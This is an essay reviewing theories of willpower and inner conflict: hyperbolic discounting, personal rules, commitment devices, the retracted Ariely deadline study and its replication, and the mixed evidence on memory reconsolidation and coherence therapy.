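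Drugs that alter both beliefs and willpower are the theory's most distinctive evidence, but they don't prove that dopamine represents the same thing in both, because a drug can affect two processes that work quite differently. The bias toward stillness is also open to question. Alexander invited readers to wiggle a finger, wave an arm, jump and then roll on the floor, and predicted that most would stop before jumping. Ben Pace, a LessWrong reader, stopped there, but thought he just preferred to keep looking at his iPad. He also said he often feels like doing more when he is in the middle of exercise.

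Sotala doubted that the theory differed much from his own bidding model, though he hadn't thought of dopamine as the strength of a bid. Other readers questioned whether the theory was Bayesian. Signer saw no point in saying "evidence" instead of "weights" unless the brain really applies Bayes' theorem to ideas like the importance of homework. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, objected that Bayes' theorem leaves no free choice about how much to weigh evidence against a prior. In the example above, the drug doubles a score without any new evidence, which the theorem doesn't allow. Daniel Filan replied that one can still vary the strength of the prior.

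Filan also drew out the prediction that if someone acts against their own reasoning and it turns out badly, their reasoning should count for more next time. This resembles Sotala's idea that the brain gives more weight to whichever subsystems have predicted best. Maud seems to be a counterexample, because she regrets sleeping in day after day, yet her evening judgment doesn't gain any influence. Alexander could say that the relief of staying in bed comes first, so her brain learns the opposite lesson, but then the timing of rewards explains her behavior and the Bayesian part adds little.

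### People who seldom resist temptation

All these theories concern what happens when someone struggles with a temptation, but the people who seem best at self-control may not struggle very often. In *Is Self-Control Overrated?*, an interview with The Art of Manliness, Inzlicht says these people exercise little restraint and do well mostly because they want the right things to begin with.

*Everyday Temptations*, which is among the research linked to the interview, is an experience-sampling study. Such studies repeatedly ask people during the day what they are feeling or doing at that moment. Researchers can then count how often someone wants a thing they think they shouldn't have, and how often they resist it. Inzlicht's description suggests that successful people report few temptations to overcome. If their success came from a large supply of willpower, we might expect them to report resisting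 many.

This may also mean that questionnaires about self-control measure something else. The one Vohs and colleagues used asks people whether they agree that "I am good at resisting temptation." Someone who rarely wants a second drink could agree just as readily as someone who refuses one every night. People's scores on it made no difference to how depleted they became.

These are comparisons between people, so they don't show why some have fewer temptations. Those people may have weaker desires or better habits, or may keep tempting things out of the house. The comparisons also don't show that Maud would stop wanting to sleep if she copied an early riser's routines. But they suggest that she could gain more by changing what she faces at 6 AM than by trying to strengthen her resolve.

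### How many agents these theories need

None of these theories requires parts with goals of their own. The strength model requires only one person with a supply of energy, and Inzlicht and Schmeichel's model requires only one person whose motivation changes. In Kurzban's account, the feeling of effort influences the decision, but only by signaling that something else might be more valuable. In the expected-value theory, a single calculation adjusts the balance between two processes, neither of which needs goals.

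Alexander's theory comes closest to describing a committee, since reasoning and past reward can favor different actions. But both estimate what is best for the same person, much as Daw and colleagues' planning and habit systems do. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, commented that these descriptions differ partly in wording. A market of bidding traders can carry out the same calculation as Bayes' theorem, so a brain could do both at once. If he is right, we can't infer whether there are agents behind a behavior from how well a formula predicts it.

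Anna Salamon of CFAR described a pattern that she had taken as evidence that the mind has parts. People who plan to make an awkward request of a stranger often back out, but they are more likely to go through with it if they have written down the exact words. She explained that composing a sentence requires the cooperation of more parts of the mind than reciting one. Another reader, Viliam, suggested more simply that every choice along the way is a chance to give up. Someone who continues 90% of the time at each of five choices finishes only 59% of the time, while someone whose script leaves a single choice finishes 90% of the time. His explanation doesn't assume that the mind has parts, and it predicts that a script should help less if it still leaves several decisions to make.

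Even Maud's efforts to control her future behavior don't prove that she has parts. On an ordinary day in the example above, her best option at 6 AM is worth 6 points. Moving the alarm clock across the room the night before would cost 1 point, but if it made her certain to get up, she would end up with 9. A single system that foresees its own costs would move the clock. It is harder to explain with a single system why she might agree with the plan at night and wish in the morning that she had never made it. In a discussion of *Bayesian Willpower*, a commenter on the Beeminder forum made a similar objection to Alexander's theory, saying that nothing in it predicts such reversals of preference. Kosoy's own explanation of willpower starts from these reversals, in which a person can prefer playing games to studying now and still take steps to stop their future self from making the same choice.

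## Commitment devices and bargaining with one's future self

In *Breakdown of Will*, George Ainslie explains why preferences reverse as a temptation gets closer. *Akrasia, hyperbolic discounting, and picoeconomics* introduced the book to LessWrong readers. Ainslie treats a person as a series of selves, each drawn to the rewards closest to it in time, and calls their dealings "a relationship of limited warfare among successive selves". The name picoeconomics reflects his method of applying the economics of bargaining within a single person.

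### How preferences reverse with time

People and other animals value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward of size A after a delay D has the present value:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1 per day, and a person can choose between a reward of 6 and a reward of 10 that comes one day later. Ten days before the first reward, the smaller one is worth 6/11 ≈ 0.55 and the larger one 10/12 ≈ 0.83, so the person plans to wait. When the smaller reward becomes available, it is worth 6 and the larger is worth only 10/2 = 5, so they take the smaller one. The preference flips half a day before the smaller reward is available, when both are worth 4.

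Discounting doesn't always cause reversals. If a person discounted exponentially, with each day of delay halving a reward's value, they would also prefer the smaller reward at the last moment, by 6 to 5. But they would have preferred it by the same ratio ten days earlier, so they would never have planned to wait.

A commenter asked why evolution had given so many animals such an inconsistent discounting rule. The rule may be a side effect of uncertainty. Suppose a perfectly patient person judges future events by picturing them, and the pictures become less reliable the further ahead they look. It would be sensible for them to shrink each estimate toward a prior guess. If that guess is zero and the error variance grows in proportion to the delay D, the best correction is to multiply the estimate by 1 / (1 + kD). This person would look impatient only because they distrust their own forecasts.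 Sotala's suggestion that distant rewards lose influence because they are less certain follows similar logic.

People who expect their preferences to reverse can act beforehand. An alcoholic might move to a town where nobody sells alcohol. This is a commitment device, an arrangement by which a person restricts or penalizes their own future choices.

### Personal rules

Ainslie's other remedy requires no outside help. A person can treat today's choice as a precedent for similar choices later. Suppose the choice between 6 and 10 comes up five times, five days apart, and the person expects to choose the same way every time. At the first choice, they are then comparing two whole series:

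| Choice | Value of the smaller reward | Value of the larger reward |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| In 5 days | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| In 10 days | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| In 15 days | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| In 20 days | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Total, before rounding | 8.21 | 8.30 |

The larger rewards are worth only slightly more. With only four choices, the smaller ones would still be worth more, at 7.92 to 7.85. Bundling wouldn't help the exponential discounter above, who values the smaller reward more in every row.

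Ainslie uses the term "personal rule" for a policy of choosing the same way every time. Such a rule works only while the person believes that later choices depend on the current one. In the example, waiting today costs 1 point and gains about 1.1 points over the other four choices, so the person has to be at least 91% sure that those choices depend on today's. If the rule covers ten choices, 61% is enough.

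Exceptions are dangerous because they weaken this belief. In *Applied Picoeconomics* (2009), Scott Alexander gives the example of an alcoholic who resolves to drink "less", which lets him drink now and promise to make up for it later. If he instead allows himself a drink on his birthday, he will soon find reasons to treat other days, such as the Sunday before Cinco de Mayo, as special occasions too. A rule against all drinking leaves less room for such arguments.

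Alexander tested the idea on himself. He practically never opened a book after school, so he wrote an oath to study two hours a day for a month, specified what counted as studying, and swore it aloud in the name of several fictional deities. The oath made exceptions for emergencies and gave him five free days, because he feared that a single breach would destroy its credibility. He kept it exactly, although his earlier resolutions had failed, and said that studying felt like finishing a project with a deadline. He also advised readers not to attempt too much because of ego depletion, a theory that was more widely accepted then than it is now.

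Alexander's test covered one person for one month, with no comparison. A commenter had tried many methods, from prayer to web-blocking software, and found that each worked for a few days or months and then stopped for good. They suspected the method hardly mattered as long as they believed they had found the right one. If so, almost any new technique would have passed Alexander's test.

Ainslie's theory needs fewer agents than the word "bargaining" suggests. To make a contract with their future self, a person only has to discount hyperbolically and predict their own behavior. In *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, Ainslie writes that such contracts require neither a separate faculty of will nor brain centers with incompatible goals. Maud in the evening and Maud at 6 AM can therefore be the same process valuing the warm bed from different distances in time. This explains why she might regret her plan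 in the morning, which was hard to explain with a single calculation of effort and benefit, and it requires no coexisting parts.

### The procrastination equation

Luke Muehlhauser brought a related formula to LessWrong in *How to Beat Procrastination* (2011). It comes from Piers Steel's book *The Procrastination Equation*, and Heroic's summary of the book gives it as:

motivation = (expectancy × value) / (impulsiveness × delay)

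Expectancy is how confident a person is of succeeding, and value is how rewarding they find the task. Muehlhauser argued that people can rarely do much about the delay, so they should raise expectancy and value and reduce their impulsiveness. His follow-up, *My Algorithm for Beating Procrastination*, calls the underlying account temporal motivation theory.

The equation is a rough sketch that fails if taken literally. It gives infinite motivation for anything available immediately, and impulsiveness cancels out when one person compares two activities, because it divides both sides equally. Replacing the denominator with Ainslie's 1 + kD, where D is the delay in days, solves both problems. Suppose a student has an 80% chance of earning 10 points from an essay, or can play games worth 2 points right now. The essay wins when 8 / (1 + kD) is greater than 2. With k = 1, the payoff must be less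 than three days away, and with k = 2, less than a day and a half. More impulsive students therefore start later, as a theory of procrastination should predict.

*Breaking the Procrastination Equation*, a reply on LessWrong, objected to managing one's life around the equation. Its writer wanted to stop following it and was confident that some people already don't. The equation describes people on average, so exceptions are possible, but the writer's confidence isn't evidence that anyone can learn to be an exception.

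### Experiments with deadlines

If motivation rises as a deadline approaches, breaking a distant deadline into several nearer ones should help. For two decades the best-known evidence for this was *Procrastination, deadlines, and performance* (2002), by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch. In one of their experiments, 60 people had 21 days to proofread three documents containing 100 errors each. They earned 10 cents for every error they found and lost $1 for every day they were late. One group had a deadline every seven days, another chose its own deadlines, and a third had only the final one. People with weekly deadlines reportedly found 136 errors on average, compared with 71 for those with only the final deadline. Those who chose their own deadlines fell in between, which suggested that people know they need to commit themselves to deadlines but don't make them strict enough.

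The journal *Psychological Science* retracted the paper on September 2, 2026, as Retraction Watch reported in *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted after sleuths find signs of data tampering* (2026). Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, who run the blog Data Colada, had examined the original data. Their *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (2026) shows that 18 of the 20 people with only a final deadline had a "twin" who made exactly the same number of corrections in each of the three documents. People who did well on one document were hardly more likely to do well on another. The researchers concluded that someone had severely tampered with the data or made them up.

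The paper's other main experiment compared two sections of a course at MIT, one with evenly spaced deadlines and one in which students set their own. According to *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* (2026), 13 of the 49 final grades in the second section didn't match the marks they were supposed to be calculated from, and 12 of the 13 discrepancies favored the claim that spreading out deadlines improves grades. Wertenbroch, who says he never had access to the data, accepted that "much or all" of it was false and asked for the retraction. Ariely wrote in *An Update* (2026) that he couldn't answer the questions about the anomalies from his records or memory.

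Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*, repeated the proofreading experiment with 124 people. They doubled the payments and the fines and moved the work online. About 93% of the people who could set their own deadlines did so for the first two documents, and 89% for the third. On average, they set these deadlines about 12, 8 and 4 days before the end. But deadlines did not significantly affect how many errors people found, how late they were or how much they earned. Even in the group that submitted the most work, people turned in only 52% of the documents. An earlier run with 120 people gave almost the same results.

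The replication had about 41 people in each group, so it would often have missed a difference smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations. It rules out an effect as large as the original 2.5 standard deviations, but a modest benefit could still exist.

Hyndman and Bisin describe two other experiments in which deadlines did harm. Burger and colleagues offered people $95 for logging 75 hours of study over five weeks. Over 60% of those with only a final deadline succeeded, compared with about 40% of those who also had to log roughly 12 hours in each of the first four weeks. In an earlier experiment by Bisin and Hyndman, people could not submit a task after its deadline. They put the work off until shortly before each deadline, misjudged how hard it was and ran out of time.

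A deadline removes the chance to do the work later under better conditions, a drawback that the procrastination equation leaves out. If only the final total counts, a student with a fever in the second week can catch up in the fourth. A deadline helps only if the procrastination it prevents would have done more harm than the loss of this flexibility.

### Putting money at stake

Beeminder is an online service that fines users who fall too far behind on their goals. A user chooses a measurable goal, such as writing a certain number of words each week, and regularly reports their progress. The fine rises if they fail again.

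The example with rewards of 6 and 10 shows why the penalty should rise. At the moment of choice, the smaller reward is worth 6 to the person and the larger one 5, so any fine greater than 1 would reverse the decision if the person paid it immediately. If they pay a day later, they discount the fine by half, so it has to be greater than 2. A fine of 0.5 would be worse than none, because the person would take the smaller reward anyway and then have to pay. Few people know in advance how large a fine they need, but a penalty that rises with each lapse will eventually be large enough, though they have to pay the smaller fines first.

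The economist Anett John studied people who chose commitment contracts and then defaulted on them. In the example, this could happen if someone underestimates their own impatience and chooses a penalty that seems sufficient ten days ahead but turns out to be too small. People who most need a strong contract may therefore choose a weak one.

After the Data Colada analysis appeared, a Beeminder blog post acknowledged that its writer had still been defending the deadline study two years earlier. The post cited other research as evidence that commitment devices work, including studies of people who stake money on quitting smoking or going to the gym, and of savers who lock their money away. Beeminder sells a commitment device, so it isn't a neutral judge of this research.

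Wertenbroch cites some of the same work for a narrower claim, that demand for commitment is fairly robust. His examples include the smoking contract that Giné, Karlan and Zinman tested and the restricted savings accounts that Ashraf, Karlan and Yin offered in the Philippines. Standard economic theory has trouble explaining why anyone would want either, since someone with consistent preferences gains nothing from having fewer options. But demand doesn't show that the devices help. In Hyndman and Bisin's experiment, nearly everyone accepted deadlines that brought a risk of fines and no measurable benefit.

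To measure the benefit of a commitment device, researchers have to compare everyone who was offered it with similar people who weren't. Comparing those who accept with those who refuse could exaggerate the effect, because people who accept may be more determined to begin with. The average effect across everyone offered the device is often small, even when the device works well for those who use it. If one person in five signs a commitment contract and it raises their chance of success by 25 percentage points, the success rate of the whole group rises by only 5 points.

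Demand for commitment contracts may also be misleading. Carrera and colleagues found that it partly reflects confusion. If someone would sign a contract to visit the gym more often and another to visit it less often, we can learn little about their self-control from either signature. People may also accept a deadline because an experimenter offers it and accepting seems responsible.

### Whether self-binding is a treaty or coercion

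*Akrasia as a collective action problem* includes negotiation among its remedies, but MorningMaud, the subagent who sleeps through the alarm, can't take part in a negotiation the night before. A commenter on the piece considered conditioning her by depriving Maud of sleep the day after she sleeps in, but doubted that subagents could learn this way. The punishment would also fall on a later Maud, after the one who slept in has already had her reward.

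Ainslie's model offers a way to tell a treaty from coercion. Someone who follows a personal rule compares 8.30 with 8.21 while facing the temptation and prefers to wait, so nobody has overruled them. Someone facing a fine may also wait, but only because an earlier self made the other option worse, and at that moment they would cancel the fine if they could. Alexander's oath has elements of both. The free days and the one-month limit are concessions, as in a treaty, but he also threatened himself by saying that failure would doom him to a lifetime of laziness.

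Even a rule that people adopt willingly can harm them. According to *Akrasia, hyperbolic discounting, and picoeconomics*, Ainslie warns that such bargaining may leave people acting against both their short-term and long-term interests. Without its exceptions, Alexander's oath could have kept him studying while a relative was in the emergency room, because if he had broken it, he would have lost trust in his later oaths.

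Rationalist critics of self-binding argue that the losing part of the mind doesn't go away. In their view, people who repeatedly force themselves to work come to associate work with being forced and begin to flinch from it. They then apply more force to overcome this, and may eventually burn out. These critics prefer methods that let the parts talk to each other, such as Internal Double Crux.

PJ Eby made a similar argument without appealing to parts of the mind. A reader of the picoeconomics post had described putting off a term paper, and pictured an "arms race" in which his present self found a way around every trick his planning self devised. Eby called this "pure baloney". He thought that the reader felt bad whenever he thought of the unfinished paper, and that this had conditioned him to feel bad about writing. Eby advised removing the pressure, which would leave the reader free to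 write or not. A fine adds pressure, so on this account it should make the paper even more unpleasant to think about. The reader replied that pressure was only one of many possible causes, but agreed to try the advice.

Zack, a commenter on *Applied Picoeconomics*, rejected bargaining for the opposite reason. He recognized only one self and told himself that every minute not spent in the best possible way was a sin. He reported doing well at first, but later wrote that he had lost the knack, and later still that the approach rested on a bad model of human psychology. His story fits the claim that force stops working, but it also fits the other commenter's experience that every method eventually stops working.

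The deadline experiments are a weak test of whether people resent deadlines. Hyndman and Bisin asked people to rate on a 100-point scale how much they liked the proofreading. The average was 58.5 for people with imposed deadlines, 64.8 for those who set their own and 52.7 for those with only the final deadline. The differences weren't significant, and they point away from resentment. However, only people who submitted all three documents answered, and anyone who resented the deadlines may have quit. The low completion rate in the study by Burger and colleagues is consistent with resistance, but lost flexibility explains it just as well.

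A better test would randomly offer contracts to some people and not others, then compare how much of the activity each group does after the contracts end. If self-binding breeds resistance, the people offered a contract should do less than the others. If a contract only changes the incentives, the two groups should do about the same amount, and if it builds a habit, the people offered one should still do more.

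## Memory reconsolidation and the unlearning of emotional beliefs

Fines, deadlines and oaths give people a reason to act in spite of a feeling, but they don't change the feeling. PJ Eby's alternative was to find the memory behind the feeling and revise it. This assumes that a memory can still change after the brain has stored it. The main evidence for this assumption comes from research on memory reconsolidation, in which a reactivated memory becomes changeable for a time before the brain stores it again.

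### The rat experiment

Nader, Schafe and LeDoux reported the best-known demonstration of memory reconsolidation in *Fear memories require protein synthesis in the amygdala for reconsolidation after retrieval* (2000). They paired a tone with an electric shock until rats feared the tone. Either 1 or 14 days later, they reactivated the memory by playing the tone without a shock. Shortly afterwards, they infused anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making new proteins, into the part of the amygdala where researchers think the brain stores learned fear. Researchers already knew that anisomycin given soon after training could prevent a new fear memory from lasting. Here it did the same to an old memory, and the rats lost their fear of the tone.

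Rats that received the drug without hearing the tone again stayed afraid, so the drug didn't affect a memory that was not in use. Rats that received it six hours after the tone also stayed afraid, so the memory had apparently become stable again by then. The review *The surprising subtleties of changing fear memory* adds that the rats that lost their fear were still afraid four hours after the tone, but most of the fear was gone at 24 hours. This suggests that the drug kept the brain from storing the memory again, rather than simply making the rats calmer.

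*Memory reconsolidation in aversive and appetitive settings* describes a forerunner of this finding. Misanin and colleagues taught rats to fear a noise, then gave them an electric shock to the brain a day later. The rats forgot the fear only if they heard the noise again just before the brain shock.

Extinction also reduces fear, but it works differently. If a rat hears the tone many times without a shock, it gradually stops reacting. According to *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating*, this mostly creates a second memory, "the tone is safe", which competes with the first. The fear can therefore return with time, after a new shock, or in a different place. *Memory retrieval, reconsolidation, and extinction* reports that in rats that received anisomycin after a reminder, fear did not return with time or after a new shock. However, fear usually returns only in part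 after extinction, so extinction may weaken the first memory too.

The two processes also interfere with each other. *How Fear Memory is Updated*, a 2025 review, describes rats that received anisomycin in the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory, after extinction. They lost what they had learned from extinction and kept the fear. Whether a drug given after a reminder removes a fear or protects it can thus depend on how long the reminder lasts and where the drug is given.

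The strength of the memory also matters. In *Using Extinction-Renewal to Circumvent the Memory Strength Boundary Condition*, a drug given after a reminder had no effect on a strong fear until extinction had weakened it. Injecting drugs into the body, which is closer to what a doctor could do, has been unreliable. In one series of seven experiments with large groups of rats, researchers found no sign that propranolol, rapamycin or a combination of anisomycin and cycloheximide reduced fear of a tone. *Reactivation-Dependent Amnesia for Contextual Fear Memories* (Schroyens, Sigwald et al., 2020) reports evidence of publication bias in similar research on rats' fear of places.

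It is also uncertain whether the memory is gone. Chalkia, Weermeijer and colleagues (2019), in *Acute but Not Permanent Effects of Propranolol on Fear Memory Expression*, point to animal experiments in which a second dose of the drug brought the lost memory back. The animals may have stored the memory in a form they could retrieve only while drugged. There is good evidence that a reminder can make an animal's stored memory vulnerable for some hours, but much less agreement on when this happens and what is left afterwards.

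### Coherence therapy and the case of Richard

Bruce Ecker, Robin Ticic and Laurel Hulley applied this research to psychotherapy in their book *Unlocking the Emotional Brain*. Their method is called coherence therapy. "Coherence" refers to the idea that a symptom makes sense once we know what the person has learned, not to consistent preferences.

They call such learning an emotional schema. A schema contains memories of a problem, a model of how the problem arises and a solution to it. The symptom is often the solution. In one of their cases, which Scott Alexander retells in Slate Star Codex's *Mental Mountains* (2019), a man named Richard had good ideas in meetings at work but was too afraid to voice them. His therapy went roughly as follows:

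1. **Find the belief that makes the symptom necessary.** Richard described a father who never stopped giving his opinions and whom everyone hated for it. The therapist suggested that Richard had concluded as a child that people who speak up get hated. Richard agreed, but he remained as anxious as before.
2. **Let the belief state its case.** The therapist didn't argue with it. She had Richard write it on an index card and read it every day. She also asked him to imagine speaking in a meeting and to feel that his fear was justified, given what had happened to his father.
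3. **Find an experience that contradicts it.** Richard remembered a meeting in which he had kept an idea to himself. A coworker then proposed the same idea, and everyone congratulated him.
4. **Hold the two together.** Richard brought back the fear and, while still feeling it, recalled the coworker's success. The therapist described the contrast vividly. In coherence therapy, the therapist repeats this pairing several times.

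Ecker and his colleagues think that step 4 does what the tone and the anisomycin did in the rats. Feeling the fear makes it changeable, and the contradiction changes it before Richard's brain stores it again. They hold that a felt experience can do this but a rational argument can't, which would explain why Richard's insight in step 1 achieved nothing.

Alexander ends the story with a parody in which Richard is cured on the spot and his coworkers all become psychotherapists. "This is, after all, a therapy book," he adds. The therapist proposed the explanation and Richard accepted it, so we don't know whether she discovered a belief he already had or supplied a plausible one. The comparison with the rats is also imperfect, because anisomycin only prevents storage, whereas Richard's brain would have to store a corrected version of what he had learned.

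### Subagents as stored beliefs

Sotala summarized the book for LessWrong in October 2019. He wrote that schemas seem closely related to the "parts" of Internal Family Systems, and that in many situations a subagent probably is a schema. This moved his model toward the belief-set reading of parts, in which one system switches between sets of beliefs. Richard's silence, for instance, can be explained by his brain acting on a prediction that speaking leads to hatred, without assuming an inner guard who plots to keep him quiet.

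Sotala had prepared this step in *Subagents, trauma and rationality*, where he attributes the appearance of subagents to memory networks that have failed to integrate. A network is a set of associated memories, and someone who draws on different networks in different situations may seem like a different person in each. In one of his examples, from a textbook on trauma therapy, a small girl reaches for her father's hand just as he swings his arm back and hits her in the face. She concludes that something is wrong with her. Later rejections become linked to this memory and strengthen it, while good experiences go into another network and leave the memory unchanged.

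He attributes the separation to fear. If a memory is frightening enough, activating it sets off an alarm, and a strong alarm shuts down the reasoning that could put the memory in a new context. Because the person can't reconsider the memory in that state, the brain learns to keep it out of mind, as in Hazard's blind spot.

Sotala admits that clinicians and memory researchers disagree about whether people suppress traumatic memories. He assumes only that deliberate attempts to forget can become automatic, and cites an experiment in which people practiced forgetting words paired with a cue. Afterwards, the cue made them worse at recalling words even when it appeared too briefly to notice. This is closer to an automatic blind spot than the masking experiments in Dehaene's book. But the participants were following instructions rather than avoiding pain, and Sotala notes that nobody had repeated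 the experiment.

He also quotes a study by Linda Meyer Williams, who interviewed 136 women who, according to hospital records from 17 years earlier, had been treated for sexual abuse as children. Of these women, 38% did not recall the recorded incident. Reluctance to discuss abuse does not fully explain this, since 68% of the women reported other incidents. Ordinary forgetting could explain part of the result, because women who were younger at the time were more likely to have forgotten.

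### Alexander's mountains

In *Mental Mountains*, Alexander is more interested in why Richard needed a cure than in the cure itself. Richard already remembered his coworker's success and knew that his fear was unreasonable, but neither affected the fear. Alexander compares the mind to a country of valleys separated by high mountains. Each valley holds some beliefs, and consciousness is a capital that can send messengers to any of them. The messengers carry only short letters, so the capital may learn what a valley believes without learning why, and it can't send back enough information to change the belief. He describes coherence therapy as building roads from the capital to two valleys at once.

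Alexander connects this to predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly makes predictions and corrects them when they are wrong. The neuroscientists Karl Friston and Robin Carhart-Harris use the theory to explain the effects of psychedelic drugs. They propose that high-level priors, the brain's most general assumptions, can have so much weight that contrary evidence doesn't change them, and that psychedelics temporarily reduce this weight. Alexander compares this to making the mountains vanish for a while, and asks whether the two accounts describe the same thing.

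They are similar, but a simple formula shows how they differ. If the brain combines a prior with new evidence according to their weights, then:

new belief = (prior weight × prior + evidence weight × evidence) ÷ (prior weight + evidence weight)

Suppose Richard rates the danger of speaking at 90 out of 100, with a weight of 9. A meeting that goes well is evidence for a rating of 10, with a weight of 1. His new rating is (9 × 90 + 1 × 10) ÷ 10 = 82. If a drug cuts the weight of the prior to 1, the same meeting lowers the rating to 50. Without the drug, it would take nine good meetings to reach 50. In Ecker's account, however, the schema is cut off from the evidence, so the rating stays at 90 however many meetings go well, until Richard brings the schema and the evidence to mind together.

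The numbers are invented, but they show that ordinary good experiences should help slowly in the first account and not at all in the second. Richard had presumably spent years watching colleagues speak up without being hated for it, which favors the second account. But a large enough prior weight in the first account would produce much the same result.

Alexander also explains why a brain would have such barriers. He learned how to behave in Japan while living there for a few years, then dropped almost all of it when he returned to the United States, apart from a habit of bowing when someone handed him an object. A brain that applied every lesson everywhere would constantly make mistakes, so brains have to keep some lessons apart, and they sometimes separate things that belong together. This explanation covers more cases than Sotala's because it doesn't require a painful experience. Alexander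 doubted Internal Family Systems, partly because none of his own parts answered when he tried questioning them, but he accepted the idea that parts are poorly connected beliefs.

One reader objected to the landscape metaphor. People keep comparing the brain to the latest technology (a watch, a hydraulic system, a computer and now an artificial neural network), and the reader suspected these comparisons give a false sense of insight. The objection has some merit here, because "high mountains" only restates that the evidence failed to reach the belief.

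### Attempts to rewrite fear in people

If new information can replace anisomycin, this should be easier to show with simple fears than with childhood beliefs. *Memory destabilization is critical for the success of the reactivation–extinction procedure* describes a 2009 experiment in which Monfils and colleagues played rats a feared tone once, waited 10 or 60 minutes, and then began ordinary extinction training. The fear did not return on any of the usual tests. The single tone was supposed to make the memory changeable, so that the training could alter it instead of creating a competing one.

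*Updating Fearful Memories with Extinction Training during Reconsolidation* outlines a 2010 experiment in which Schiller and colleagues adapted the procedure for people. On the first day, participants learned to expect a mild shock when they saw a certain image. On the second day, everyone went through extinction, one group 10 minutes after a reminder, another six hours after a reminder and a third with no reminder. On the third day, fear returned in the six-hour and no-reminder groups but not in the 10-minute group. The experiment was the closest thing to a laboratory model of what Ecker and his colleagues say happened to Richard.

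Other researchers have mostly failed to reproduce the retrieval-extinction effect. Golkar, Bellander and colleagues (2012), in *Are fear memories erasable?*, taught people to fear two images and gave a reminder of only one before extinction. Fear of that image came back anyway, both in an experiment with images that people readily learn to fear and in one with neutral images. Luyten and Beckers (2017), in *A preregistered, direct replication attempt of the retrieval-extinction effect*, also could not reproduce the finding by Monfils and colleagues in rats.

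*No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans* was the most direct test in people, a large preregistered replication of the main conditions from 2010. The researchers found no benefit from giving a reminder before extinction. Their work took longer than expected because the 2010 report had misdescribed its rules for excluding participants. Researchers in this field often exclude people who never learned the fear or never lost it, and a different cutoff can change the result. Chalkia, Van Oudenhove and Beckers (2020), in *Preventing the return of fear in humans using reconsolidation update mechanisms*, reanalyzed the original data to check the 2010 analysis. Chambers and McIntosh (2020), who introduced both papers in the journal *Cortex*, called this reanalysis "painstaking".

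*A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* (Anderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 242 studies of fear that returns after extinction. They report that only a minority of attempts have replicated the benefit of a reminder, and one of the failed attempts had 244 participants. The studies differed too much to combine statistically, so the review gives no average effect. A small benefit could still exist.

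Even when a reminder reduces fear, reconsolidation may not be the cause. *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales*, from December 2025, reports three experiments, with 57, 79 and 75 people. A reminder before extinction reduced fear soon after the training, at a stage when the rats of Nader and his colleagues had still been afraid. The effect also extended to images that people had not been reminded of, and it disappeared when the researchers disrupted activity in the prefrontal cortex with magnetic pulses. They concluded that this early effect is not reconsolidation, and suggested that people were suppressing the memory. A reviewer saw no reason why a reminder should make suppression easier, and pointed out that the larger replication had failed.

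### Propranolol

Anisomycin is too toxic for people, so researchers have used propranolol, which blocks some effects of adrenaline and related chemicals. *Verbal manipulations of learning expectancy do not enhance reconsolidation* summarizes the early successes. In several experiments, people who took propranolol around the time of a reminder no longer startled more strongly at the image they had learned to fear. Brunet and colleagues had people recall a traumatic event and then gave them either propranolol or a placebo. A week later, the propranolol group showed smaller changes in heart rate and sweating when they listened to a description of the event. Later studies repeated this finding, but all the participants knew they were getting the drug.

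Many of these experiments also failed. *In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation* reports that about 40 participants all took propranolol after a reminder, but their fear of a picture of a spider or a gun was no weaker two days after conditioning. The title of a paper by Chalkia, Weermeijer and colleagues indicates that the effect they found did not last. But *Propranolol-induced inhibition of unconditioned stimulus-reactivated fear memory prevents the return of fear* (Deng, Shi and colleagues, 2020) reports success when the reminder was the unpleasant event itself rather than the image associated with it.

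Defenders of reconsolidation can attribute the failures to reminders that didn't make the memory changeable. They may be right, but nobody can directly observe a memory becoming changeable in a living person. If researchers' only evidence that a memory became changeable is that it changed, no failure can count against the theory.

Merel Kindt's laboratory in Amsterdam tried to avoid this problem by specifying in advance when a reminder should work. An earlier study there suggested that the reminder must include a surprise, such as an expected shock that doesn't come, but that too many surprises lead to ordinary extinction. Coherence therapy relies on a similar principle, since Richard's memory of his coworker is meant to contradict what he expects. Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues repeated the study in the same laboratory for *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*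 (2022). They compared one surprise with none and with several, gave every participant propranolol, and found no sign of reconsolidation after a single surprise. They caution that the data are hard to interpret. Still, if the laboratory that proposed the condition can't reliably produce the effect, a therapist is unlikely to know when it has occurred. Some experiments suggest that reconsolidation can alter fear in people, but researchers don't yet have a dependable way to trigger it.

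### Whether reconsolidation explains therapy

Richard could have improved without any reconsolidation. He repeatedly imagined speaking in a meeting while in a room where nothing bad happened. This resembles exposure therapy, which works largely through extinction. If he only learned a competing lesson through extinction, the fear may return after a humiliating meeting or in a new job, whereas it should not return if the original belief changed. But a case report can't show which happened, because many people who go through extinction don't relapse either.

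Ecker and his colleagues go further and say that every effective therapy changes emotional memories by reconsolidation, whether the therapist knows it or not. This makes the claim harder to test, because the success of a different therapy counts as support for it. Therapists could test it by adapting the six-hour comparison from the rat experiment. They could have one group of patients recall the contradicting experience while the fear is active, and another group recall it the next day, after the memory has had time to become stable. If both groups improved equally, the improvement would not depend on the timing that reconsolidation requires. There is little controlled research on coherence therapy, and its supporters argue mainly from cases like Richard's and from the animal experiments.

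Patihis (2015), in *Let's be skeptical about reconsolidation and emotional arousal in therapy*, criticized Lane and colleagues' broader version of the same argument. He questioned whether strong emotion causes improvement at all, and noted that earlier therapies built on intense emotion or on altering memories had also begun with great optimism. Sotala acknowledges one danger, that therapists can implant false memories. Someone who looks for a childhood scene behind every difficulty may come to remember one that never happened.

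All this weakens Sotala's conclusion that people need to "dig up and address" past traumas to change their minds. One of his own examples also counts against it. He never learned to tie his shoelaces as a child, and was so embarrassed at the thought of asking someone to teach him that he wore shoes without laces well into adulthood and came to think of this as his preference. In his model, the embarrassment had created a small protector. He solved the problem by watching a video for parents teaching their children.

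## Internal Double Crux and other techniques for inner conflict

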